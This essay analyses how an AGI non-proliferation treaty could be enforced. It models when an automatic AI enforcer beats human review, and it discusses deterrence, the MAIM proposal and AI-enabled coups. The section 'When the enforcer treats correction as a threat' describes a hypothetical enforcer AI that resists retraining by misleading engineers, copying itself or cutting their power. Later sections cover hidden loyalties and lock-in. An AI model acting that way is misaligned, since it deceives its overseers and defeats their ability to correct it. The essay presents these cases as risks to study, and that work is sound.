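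Keeping existing chips in use also shortens breakout time. The drafters estimate that if states destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, leaving plenty of time for diplomacy. They kept the chips because today's AI is useful, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce would be enough. They accept that governments could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends, but think an unrestricted race carries more of that risk.

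In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025), one of the drafters, is less confident about verification. He expects inspectors to find large data centres but is unsure about small ones, and he says methods for checking what chips are doing are still in early-stage research. He also calls the ban on AI research, which is very hard to verify, one of the plan's weak points.

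The plan depends heavily on that research ban. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, 16 H100s could match the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP training run in about 27 days instead of two years. A cluster that small is legal without monitoring and has no cooling towers that satellites could detect.

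## When acting without waiting for humans pays: a model of delay and error

Governments take time to respond, and sometimes they won't respond at all. An AI system that acts by itself avoids both problems, but then nobody can catch a false alarm before it does damage. A small model helps to compare these drawbacks. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AGI treaty, so the model is useful mainly for finding out which numbers matter most.

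### How often a single alarm is right

Suppose an AI monitor checks 5,000 sites, one of which hides a covert project. It flags a real project 95% of the time and an innocent site once in 1,000. On average, one sweep produces 0.95 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is true is

0.95 / (0.95 + 5) ≈ 16%.

About five out of six of the monitor's alarms are false, even though its error rates are low. People who judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare its target is commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that spots computer break-ins. They limit this monitor too. Raising its detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct from 16% to only 17%, while cutting its false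 alarm rate to one in 10,000 would increase that share to 66%.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a more extreme case. US aviation officials once considered a luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Bombs are so rare that the scanner would have raised an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true alarm.

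The result depends heavily on how many sites the monitor has to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If the error rates stayed the same, an alarm would have a 42–74% chance of being correct among the larger sites but only a 3–9% chance in the wider group. A covert site of 0.1 megawatts could also pass for one of millions of ordinary mid-size businesses. Searching one million of them would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

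The error rates would also change. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. As better algorithms let smaller clusters do forbidden work, the monitor would therefore miss more projects and accuse more innocent owners.

The 16% figure also depends on the assumption that a covert project exists. If there were only a 10% chance of one somewhere among the 5,000 sites, a single alarm would be right about 2% of the time.

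### What a second check adds

Now suppose the monitor runs a second check on each flagged site, and this check confirms 90% of real projects and 1.8% of innocent sites, a ratio of 50 to 1. After the first alarm, the odds that a site has a real project are 0.95 to 5, or 0.19 to 1. If the second check confirms the alarm, the odds rise 50-fold to 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. But the monitor misses more projects, because only about 86% of real ones are flagged by both checks.

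The model assumes that the second check alone can multiply the odds by 50, which is demanding. Swets and colleagues discuss HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom had the virus. For an employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive follow-up, the calculated probability of infection was still only 13%. By those figures, the two tests together multiplied the odds of infection by about 50.

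The multiplication is also valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that an innocent site that fools one is no more likely to fool the other. Swets and colleagues point out that counting the same information twice inflates the final probability. In the example of the undeclared building, an infrared image showing waste heat would add little to a photograph of cooling towers, because a cryptocurrency mine would also have cooling towers and give off waste heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes a similar problem with some methods of searching underground, which may not distinguish a data centre from other construction. Records from data-centre suppliers, one of the sources listed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would be a better second check because they could show what equipment the owner bought.

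Even a modest overlap between the two checks' false alarms makes them less reliable together. Suppose one in ten of the innocent sites that set off the first alarm always triggers the second check too, perhaps because it is a mine with unusual cooling. The probability that a site flagged by both checks is a covert project then falls from 90% to about 60%.

### The condition for automatic action

With these probabilities, we can compare an AI that acts on an alarm at once with one that reports it to humans and waits. Write:

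- **P** for the chance that the alarm is true
- **q** for the chance that the project finishes while humans deliberate
- **r** for the chance that humans fail to act on a true alarm although there is still time
- **h** for the chance that humans catch a false alarm and leave the site alone
- **L** for the loss from a completed project (earlier, in the inequality about breakout time, L stood for a delay)
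- **C** for the cost of a wrongful strike

Assume for now that automatic action always works. Its only expected cost is then (1 − P) × C, from striking innocent sites. Human review has two expected costs. If the alarm is true, the project may finish first or humans may fail to act, which costs P × (q + (1 − q) × r) × L. If the alarm is false, humans may miss the mistake, which costs (1 − P) × (1 − h) × C. Automatic action is cheaper when

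P × (q + (1 − q) × r) × L > (1 − P) × h × C.

The left side is the loss that automatic action prevents, and the right side is the harm that human review would have prevented. If q = 0.05, r = 0.3 and h = 0.9, the expression in brackets is 0.335, so about a third of the detected projects would succeed under human review. After one alarm, at P = 0.16, L must exceed about 14 C to justify automatic action. After two independent checks, at P = 0.90, the threshold is only about 0.28 C. The second check lowers the threshold by a factor of 50, even though the AI acts no faster.

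The speed of human deliberation matters little with these inputs. If humans could deliberate instantly, so that q was zero, the threshold for L would rise only from 14 C to about 16 C. If they took just as long but always acted in the end, so that r was zero, it would rise to 95 C. Most of the case for automation therefore comes from political paralysis, which governments could reduce by other means. Under the MIRI draft, either of two states can block a finding, whereas the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* needs only a majority of fifteen. If a better voting rule cut r from 0.3 to 0.05, L would have to exceed 49 C for automatic action after a single alarm to be better than waiting.

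q could be much larger than 0.05. If the monitor is equally likely to find a project at any point in its life, q is roughly the time spent deliberating divided by the time the project takes. With the 5.74-month breakout time in Gan's model, q reaches 0.05 after about nine days of deliberation. The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the plan, the group thinks governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. If so, humans could deliberate for six months before q reached 0.05. That estimate assumes the agreement is otherwise well run, and the summary warns that such agreements become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

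The condition is a special case of a result in signal detection theory, which studies how to decide from ambiguous evidence. Any detector has a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also accuses more innocent ones. In the formula that Swets and colleagues present, the best threshold is the point at which the evidence is S times likelier to come from a real case than from an innocent one, where

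S = (chance of an innocent case / chance of a real case) × (stakes if innocent / stakes if real).

The stakes in each case are the benefit of deciding correctly plus the harm of deciding wrongly. In the model, they are 0.9 C for an innocent site and 0.335 L for a real project. With 4,999 innocent sites to one real project, S is about 13,400 × C / L. The first alarm is 950 times as likely at a real project as at an innocent site, and dividing 13,400 by 950 gives the same 14 as before.

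Great danger alone doesn't justify letting an AI act on weak evidence. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to show that how much evidence is enough also depends on the base rate. Manufacturers of the HIV tests made the mistake of leaving the thresholds unchanged as the tests spread from low-risk blood donors, 30 in 100,000 of whom were infected, to visitors at methadone clinics, 45,000 in 100,000 of whom were. If the stakes were the same for both groups, the best value of S would have fallen from about 3,000 to nearly 1. A treaty monitor set up for large data centres would also need its threshold adjusted before anyone used it to search small ones.

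### Making errors cheaper

C is much smaller for a reversible response, such as suspending chip licences, than for a missile strike. Reversible enforcement also keeps some of the value of human review, even though the review comes afterwards.

A suspension could end after a fixed time unless humans confirm it, or it could last until they lift it. The table shows how large L must be for each kind of suspension, and for an irreversible strike, to be better than waiting for humans, assuming that an innocent owner loses 1% of C while a suspension is under review.

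| Automatic response | After one alarm (P = 0.16) | After two checks (P = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible strike | 14 C | 0.28 C |
| Suspension that ends unless humans confirm it | 1.4 C | 0.03 C |
| Suspension that lasts until humans lift it | 0.14 C | 0.003 C |

A suspension that ends by itself gives humans time to deliberate, but the project restarts if they can't agree. One that lasts until humans lift it keeps the project stopped even if they can't agree, which is why it does so well in the table. However, the table is based on the assumption that humans restore power to every innocent site they recognise. Engineers may be able to restore power in a minute, but a divided council might fail to authorise it, especially if one member benefits from a rival's data centre staying off. If deadlock blocked 30% of those restorations and made the suspensions permanent, L would have to exceed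 4.3 C instead of 0.14 C.

Responses of different severity can have different thresholds. Swets and colleagues describe this in breast-cancer screening, where a 5% probability of cancer may be enough to order another scan or a biopsy, but not to start treatment. For a treaty, one alarm might justify an inspection, two independent checks might justify a short suspension, and destroying a building would require much more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times as a similar middle course in computer security, because responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

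### Reviewers who follow the machine, and strikes that fail

The model treats h as a fixed property of the human reviewers. In practice, they would see the machine's verdict before forming their own and might simply agree with it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse people working with automated alarms in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms.

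If reviewers deferred to the machine so much that h fell from 0.9 to 0.3, L would have to exceed only 4.7 C for automatic action after one alarm to be the better choice. Automation would look better only because the review had become nearly worthless. Giving reviewers their own evidence, and time to study it before they see the machine's conclusion, could raise h again.

The chance that humans fail to act, r, isn't fixed either. People who hear many false alarms stop responding, so a monitor that often raises them causes some of the inaction that its supporters might cite as a reason to automate. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials wondered whether one true warning in 20 was enough to keep pilots reacting quickly. The US regulator had ordered airlines to switch off collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. About one in six of the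 treaty monitor's alarms is true, which is better than one in 20, but among 30,000 small sites the rate would be about one in 30.

The model also assumes that automatic enforcement always stops the project. Suppose instead that it fails 20% of the time, for example because the owner can bypass the remote switch, while inspectors who take the chips away always succeed. The threshold for L then rises from 14 C to 35 C. If automatic enforcement failed more than 33.5% of the time and humans could not step in afterwards, it would be worse than waiting however large L was, because human review fails to stop only 33.5% of projects.

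Finally, the condition covers a single alarm and leaves out the danger that the enforcer poses the rest of the time. With the numbers above, automatic action prevents an average loss of about 0.32 L per covert project. If such a project appeared in only one year out of 100, automatic action would be worthwhile only if the enforcer had less than about a 0.3% chance per year of causing a loss of L itself.

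### When every copy makes the same mistake

If the same AI model judges every site, its false alarms will tend to occur in the same sweep. For example, a software update might cause it to misread a new cooling system that hundreds of data centres have just installed. An average of five false alarms per sweep could mean that the enforcer wrongly shuts down five sites every time, or that it wrongly shuts down 500 sites in one sweep out of 100 and none in the others.

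The harm differs, though. If five data centres shut down, their customers can move to others, but if 500 do, there may be nowhere to move, so the harm could be far more than 100 times as great. The model leaves this out because it counts C separately for each site.

Human review is especially valuable against this kind of error. An official who sees 500 accusations in one morning will suspect that the detector is faulty, since 500 covert projects are very unlikely to have started overnight. A rule that lets an automatic enforcer act against only two or three sites before a person has to look could provide some of the same protection. But a violator who knew about the rule could use up the limit by provoking false alarms elsewhere just before starting a forbidden run.

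Shared errors also weaken the second check. A second copy of the same model will usually agree with the first, whether or not the first is right, so its agreement is worth much less than a factor of 50. It will also miss what the first copy misses, and a disguise that works at one site will work at all of them. A different model trained on the same data could have some of the same blind spots. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as they study detections. For a treaty monitor, that would mean finding out what made it flag each innocent site and which other sites have the same feature.

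### When the loss is almost infinite

Many supporters of a treaty believe that a completed project could kill everyone. If so, L, the loss from a completed project, might be at least a million times C, the harm from wrongly destroying one data centre. At a million times, automatic action beats human review even if the alarm has only a one in 370,000 chance of being true. Once L exceeds about 13,400 C, the condition holds even for a site picked at random with no alarm, so the enforcer should shut down all 5,000 sites without looking at any of them.

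Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a huge reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt. If you decide only by multiplying probabilities by values, you have to give him your wallet.

One response is to cap the loss, so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount. The answer then depends on the cap, and any one figure is hard to defend over another. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. This works badly when applied to each site separately, because a one-in-5,000 chance looks negligible at every site even when we know that one of them hides a project. A third response is to distrust the inputs. Nobody can tell a probability of one in 370,000 from one in 10 million for an event that has never happened, so a decision that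 depends on the difference is poorly supported.

The enormous loss L may also appear on both sides of the condition, because a wrongful strike could start a war. Turchin and colleagues acknowledged that stopping a project in another country could count as an act of war. If a wrongful strike has some chance of starting a war as bad as the completed project, C is that chance multiplied by L, and L cancels out. After a single alarm, an automatic strike is then worse than human review if the chance of such a war is above about 7%, however bad the completed project would be.

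## Automatic enforcement as a commitment that deters

The comparison between automatic action and human review treated the number of covert projects as fixed. An automatic enforcer might also lower that number, since a government may never start a project it expects to lose. To be deterred, the government only has to believe that the enforcer will act in cases where humans would back down, even if it doesn't act quickly.

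### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Suppose the members of a treaty announce that they will destroy any covert AGI project, and then find one that belongs to a nuclear power. Destroying it could start a war, so they only protest. A violator who expects this can ignore the announcement. This is the commitment problem, in which the target has little reason to believe a threat because carrying it out would hurt the punisher.

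Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and the enemy knows it. His *Arms and Influence* (1966) explains the small American garrison in West Berlin in a similar way. The troops couldn't have held off the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war.

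In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme version of this commitment. His "doomsday machine" was a computer linked to sensors across the United States that would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions there. The machine would act without a president's decision, so an enemy could not hope that the president would back down. Kahn opposed building it, objecting that a failure would kill too many people and leave no human a chance to intervene. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that AGI could give countries new ways to bind themselves, for cooperation as well as coercion.

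Economists meet the same problem in peacetime policy. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argues for binding rules, and *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, illustrates the case with flood relief. A government wants to stop people from building on a floodplain, so it announces that it won't help anyone who does. People build there anyway because they expect the government to relent once their houses flood. If a rule made relief impossible, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need relief.

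A rule also prevents the decision-maker from acting on anything learned later. It therefore helps most where the temptation to relent is strong and late information matters little. Under an AGI treaty, the temptation to relent would be strong, but late information, such as proof that a suspect building is a cryptocurrency mine, could matter a great deal.

### How certain the response has to be

A small game shows what a more certain response is worth. A violator gains B if nobody stops its project and loses D if somebody does. (In the inequality about breakout time, D stood for a delay.) The chance that the monitor detects the project is d, and the chance that a response then stops it is p. The violator's expected gain is (1 − d × p) × B − d × p × D, so cheating doesn't pay when

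d × p > B / (B + D).

If B = 1 and D = 4, the line is at 0.2. The table gives d × p, the overall chance that somebody stops the violator, for three detection rates.

| Chance of detection (d) | Humans respond half the time (p = 0.5) | Certain response (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.075: cheating pays | 0.15: cheating pays |
| 0.30 | 0.15: cheating pays | 0.30: cheating doesn't pay |
| 0.45 | 0.225: cheating doesn't pay | 0.45: cheating doesn't pay |

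Automation raises p but not d, so it changes the violator's choice only in the middle row. With these stakes, automation makes a difference when d is between 0.2 and 0.4. Below 0.2, even a certain response fails to deter, and above 0.4, humans who respond half the time are enough. In the earlier model, human review stopped 66.5% of detected projects, and at that rate automation makes a difference only when d is between 0.2 and 0.3. If a real monitor caught 95% of projects, as the one in that model did, humans could let three-quarters of detected violators go and still deter violations.

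The line depends heavily on D. If a response only ends the project, the violator might lose no more than it had spent. If D is 0.25, the line rises to 0.8, and a monitor that finds 70% of projects can't deter even when the response is certain. Reversible enforcement has this drawback because it gives a real violator less to fear. A suspended chip licence may still stop the project, which matters more if the project could be catastrophic. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue for chips that can't be used for forbidden work, which would prevent violations and not just deter them.

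### What the target has to know

A threat deters only those who know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has switched on a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it, and an American attack sets it off. Besides announcing an AI enforcer, its owners would have to convince rivals that it will act and that they have no hidden way to call it off. Letting rivals inspect the code would help, but it would also show them what the enforcer can't detect.

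States also need to know what the rule forbids. The MIRI draft's numerical limits on training runs and chip clusters are precise enough to obey, while a rule such as "no dangerous AI" is too vague.

Deterrence also requires states to believe that they won't be punished if they comply. Schelling pointed out in 1966 that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if the person believes that standing still is safe. Let f be the chance that the enforcer wrongly punishes a complying state, and suppose the punishment is as harsh as for a real violation. With B = 1, D = 4, d = 0.3 and a certain response, a violator expects to lose 0.5. A complying state expects to lose 4f, so states do better by cheating once f is above 12.5%. Since human review catches some false alarms, removing it raises f as well as p and can weaken deterrence overall.

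States would worry about the intentions of an AI enforcer's owners as well as the AI's errors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. The state tries to signal that it won't use this advantage against a rival's sovereignty, because the rival might otherwise attack first. The owners of a powerful AI enforcer would have to send much the same signal.

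### What can go wrong with a binding threat

The owners of an automatic enforcer lose the power to forgive violations. Suppose a government discovers that one of its ministries has hidden an AGI project, confesses to the other states, and offers to hand over the chips. The other states would probably want to accept, but an enforcer with no provision for confessions would destroy the site anyway, and the next government in that position would keep quiet.

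A veto window restores governments' ability to forgive a violation, but it also brings back the commitment problem, because a violator can act in the hope of a veto. The chance of a veto depends on who has to agree to it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must agree to start a response. If they instead had to agree to *cancel* an automatic suspension, neither could rescue itself or an ally alone, and the suspension would stay in force if they disagreed. The response would be almost as certain as without a veto, and the two governments could still correct a mistake they both recognised.

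Deterrence does not prevent accidents, because nobody chooses them. An automatic enforcer may also tempt third parties to fake the signs that trigger it, for instance with forged chip sales and a suspicious power load. A country might do this to make two rivals fight or to get rid of a competitor's data centre. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could enable deception on a broad scale, including by third parties. Human investigators can fall for a forgery too, but they can also ask who would gain from it.

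The target might attack the enforcer first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first nuclear strike is worthwhile. Add the attacker's upfront loss to the expected damage from retaliation, then divide the sum by the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. The value of winning must exceed the result. If the upfront loss is 1 and retaliation would do 100 in damage, winning must be worth more than about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, and more than 910 when it has a 10% chance. A force that can survive a first strike therefore discourages one. The paper argues that the loser of an AGI race has no such force, because the winner would dominate it in every domain.

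An enforcer that depended on a single control centre would be a tempting target, and a violator close to AGI would only need to disable it until the project was finished. The owners could protect the enforcer by spreading it over many hardened sites, but then they might also find it hard to switch off.

Other states can also threaten the owners of an enforcement system, most easily before the owners switch it on. Afterwards, a state that has lost a data centre may retaliate whether or not a human ordered the strike. It could automate its retaliation in advance. Each side would then have a system that the other's threats could not stop, and a single false alarm could set off both.

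### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could make similar threats but leave the decisions to humans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin by secretly degrading training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty. The proposal also asks states to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.

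Much of the criticism concerns detection. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials of two US administrations in January 2025. A government might also mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the owner only wants to offer cloud computing. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack on suspicion.

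States could ask for inspections to reduce this uncertainty, and Hendrycks et al. expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to get them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because the threat needs a red line that rivals can monitor, and they can't monitor it without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a usable red line, which is a huge fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI without humans. They say that, on most projections, superintelligence would come months to years after that point, leaving rivals time to act. MIRI thinks this period could be too short, and that waiting for this sign means reacting at the last possible moment.

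Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some ambiguity. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This argument suits MAIM better than it suits an automatic enforcer. Governments can clarify a vague line by talking to each other as a case develops, but a machine needs a definite condition in advance, and states can't be sure of obeying a condition they don't know.

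Critics also doubt that states would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the target could deter the sabotage. The US nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a serious enough cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

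Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it doesn't need the guaranteed retaliation that nuclear deterrence relies on. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. This is a fair reply for a quiet cyberattack, but a missile strike is hard to disguise. Automating the attack would remove the attacker's hesitation without making the victim any less likely to retaliate.

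The threat may also be too weak. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage. In the game above, D would then be close to zero, and no response could deter cheating. MIRI doubts that sabotage would end a programme, since developers can go back to a saved version of their model. The Stuxnet worm was built to wreck centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going. MIRI does allow that a high chance of failure might deter cautious leaders even when the expected gain favours cheating.

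Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but they still see value in slowing it down, pushing it towards less risky methods and making it spend money on protection. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits don't show that the state would have been deterred from starting.

More recently, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China or the United States would be very unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They think either might risk it if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A response would then be least likely early on, when there was still time to negotiate, and most likely when little time remained. A rule fixed in advance could help if it were triggered by something inspectors could observe early.

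MIRI therefore proposes drawing red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Mazarr would prefer that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and protect their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of slowing AI down. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently from one of MAIM's proposers, instead recommends that states keep their projects vulnerable, perhaps by agreeing to centralise their compute.

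Resilience may calm fears of a first strike, but it would also shield a forbidden project from sabotage ordered by a government or a machine. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress without halting it permanently. It warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

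## How an enforcing AI could seize or entrench power

The better governments protect their data centres against sabotage, the more powerful an enforcer has to be to stop a forbidden project inside one. The enforcer keeps that power even when there is no project to stop. It might have the wrong goals and resist people who try to correct them. A person or a government might take control of it and use it against rivals. The arrangement might also outlast the emergency that justified it. All of this rests on argument rather than experience. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on how AI could lead to totalitarian rule, notes that even AI-enabled coups have had little empirical study.

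### Why an enforcer needs dangerous abilities

An AI that stops covert projects has to see into closed places such as private networks and military sites. It also needs a way to disable computers against their owners' will, and a cyberattack that can stop a training run can also shut down a hospital's computers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists cyber offence among the abilities that would help a small group seize a state, along with weapons design, strategic planning and persuasion.

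The enforcer also has to withstand violators' attempts to switch it off, whether by hacking it, bribing technicians or cutting its power. Under a treaty led by the United States and China, the states best able to cheat would also be the ones running the enforcer, so its defences have to work against them too. If either government could switch it off alone, either could do so and then cheat. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but a faulty enforcer would then keep running whenever one of them gained from the fault.

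Which of these abilities an enforcer needs depends on its job. A system that only declines to renew chip licences doesn't have to hack anything, but one that hunts for smuggled chips in a hostile country needs all of them.

### When the enforcer treats correction as a threat

Suppose an enforcer's only goal is to prevent forbidden training runs. After a year, its engineers discover that it mistakes a new cooling system for a sign of covert work, and they plan to take it offline for a week and retrain it. The enforcer calculates that a violator could use that week, and that the retrained version might ignore sites it now flags. The retraining would also need a large data centre running many chips, which is what the enforcer looks for. It could mislead the engineers, copy itself elsewhere or cut the power to their building. An enforcer could do these things without ambition or malice if the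 correction would set back its goal and its owners had given it the necessary tools.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has more power and resources and is better able to survive. They add that an AI doesn't have to be conscious to be a threat. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that this kind of power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

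Goertzel expects his AI Nanny to avoid the problem. He says that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. But the enforcer in the example resisted correction because it kept its original goals. The nanny's strong inhibition against changing its goals would make the same mistake harder to fix.

Goertzel also answers Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. In Goertzel's view, Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary, so they apply only to an AI competing with others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such competitors. But an enforcer has opponents by design, and some might have powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues' argument applies even to an AI without competitors.

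Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that a safe nanny poses most of the problems of a fully safe AI, one that keeps good goals however intelligent it becomes. In his 2011 article, Goertzel rejects a stronger claim, that the nanny would be *harder* to build, as wholly implausible. A fully safe AI has to preserve its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself, which raises unsolved problems, and its builders can't be sure what something far more intelligent than themselves will do. The nanny mostly avoids both difficulties because it doesn't rewrite itself radically. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* thought Goertzel was overconfident about his ability to design a working nanny, but agreed that it would probably take less understanding than a fully safe AI.

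Both sides could be right. Goertzel avoids the hard problem of preserving the nanny's goals through upgrades, but the nanny still needs the right goals, has to interpret them as its builders intended, and has to accept correction. The problem of preserving its goals may also return. When asked how the nanny would notice a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison may fit people working without AI, but not a covert project that already has an AI nearly as capable as the nanny. To stay ahead of such a project, the nanny would need upgrades, and its builders would have to preserve its goals through each one.

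The way AI has developed also weakens Goertzel's reply. He thought that turning an AGI into a nanny would be manageable if the AGI had explicit goals that its designers could write down, and possibly much harder if they barely understood its internal workings. He expected the first kind of AGI. The MIRI draft points out that today's AI systems get their behaviour from automated training, which sets billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can adjust by hand to give a system a particular goal.

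### When a person or a government controls the enforcer

An enforcer that obeys its owners perfectly could also be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems could replace those people, and a leader could make the replacements loyal to one person.

This could happen openly. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a government under military pressure rushes to deploy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. An enforcer trained to obey both a treaty and its host government would also lack clear guidance on which to obey first.

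Someone could also gain control of the enforcer in secret. The head of an AI company might tell the company's AI workers to make the next generation of AI loyal to him, and each generation would do the same to the next until one of them ran the enforcer. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, but they expected it to become much easier as AI took over AI research.

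They also worry about a few people having access to abilities that nobody else can match. If an enforcer has to be more capable than the AI a treaty allows others to have, the treaty deliberately creates that situation. Outsiders would then struggle to check the enforcer for hidden loyalties, because its developers would know far more about how to hide them.

A government that controlled the enforcer could start with small abuses. It might punish real violations abroad while overlooking borderline ones at home, then accept weaker evidence against a rival's data centres. Each shutdown would look like ordinary enforcement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a state uses superintelligence to stop every other AI programme by force. Whoever controlled that system could also overthrow the state's own government in a "snap coup".

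The people most willing to seize such a system may be the worst people to control it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post about AGIs that follow human orders, argues that the first owner to attack would probably win, and the discussion adds that ethical owners would hesitate longest. The post describes a hopeful outcome in which the first groups to control AGI declare a global moratorium and use their AGI to enforce it. That outcome depends on the restraint of a few people whom nobody else can overrule.

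Human capture of an enforcing AI could also lead to a takeover by the AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone using AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other humans to control it, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself.

### When a temporary regime never ends

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. For a difficult decision, it could consult a fresh copy of its original AI, whose values would not have drifted, or take a majority vote among many AIs. If it already dominated the world, it could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

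Majority voting corrects random drift. If each of five AIs has an independent 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five inherited a mistake from the original, they will vote for it every time, so the methods that keep an enforcer faithful to its founders also preserve the founders' errors.

One of Finnveden and colleagues' example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Their case for such long stability assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers create the institution and let it defend itself, an arrangement close to a treaty with an autonomous enforcer. They claim only that this is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody might want to build something they couldn't later change. They also assume that AGI is available, so lock-in would be harder under a treaty that denied AGI to everyone, including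 its own enforcer. But they think AI that is well below human level in some areas might be enough.

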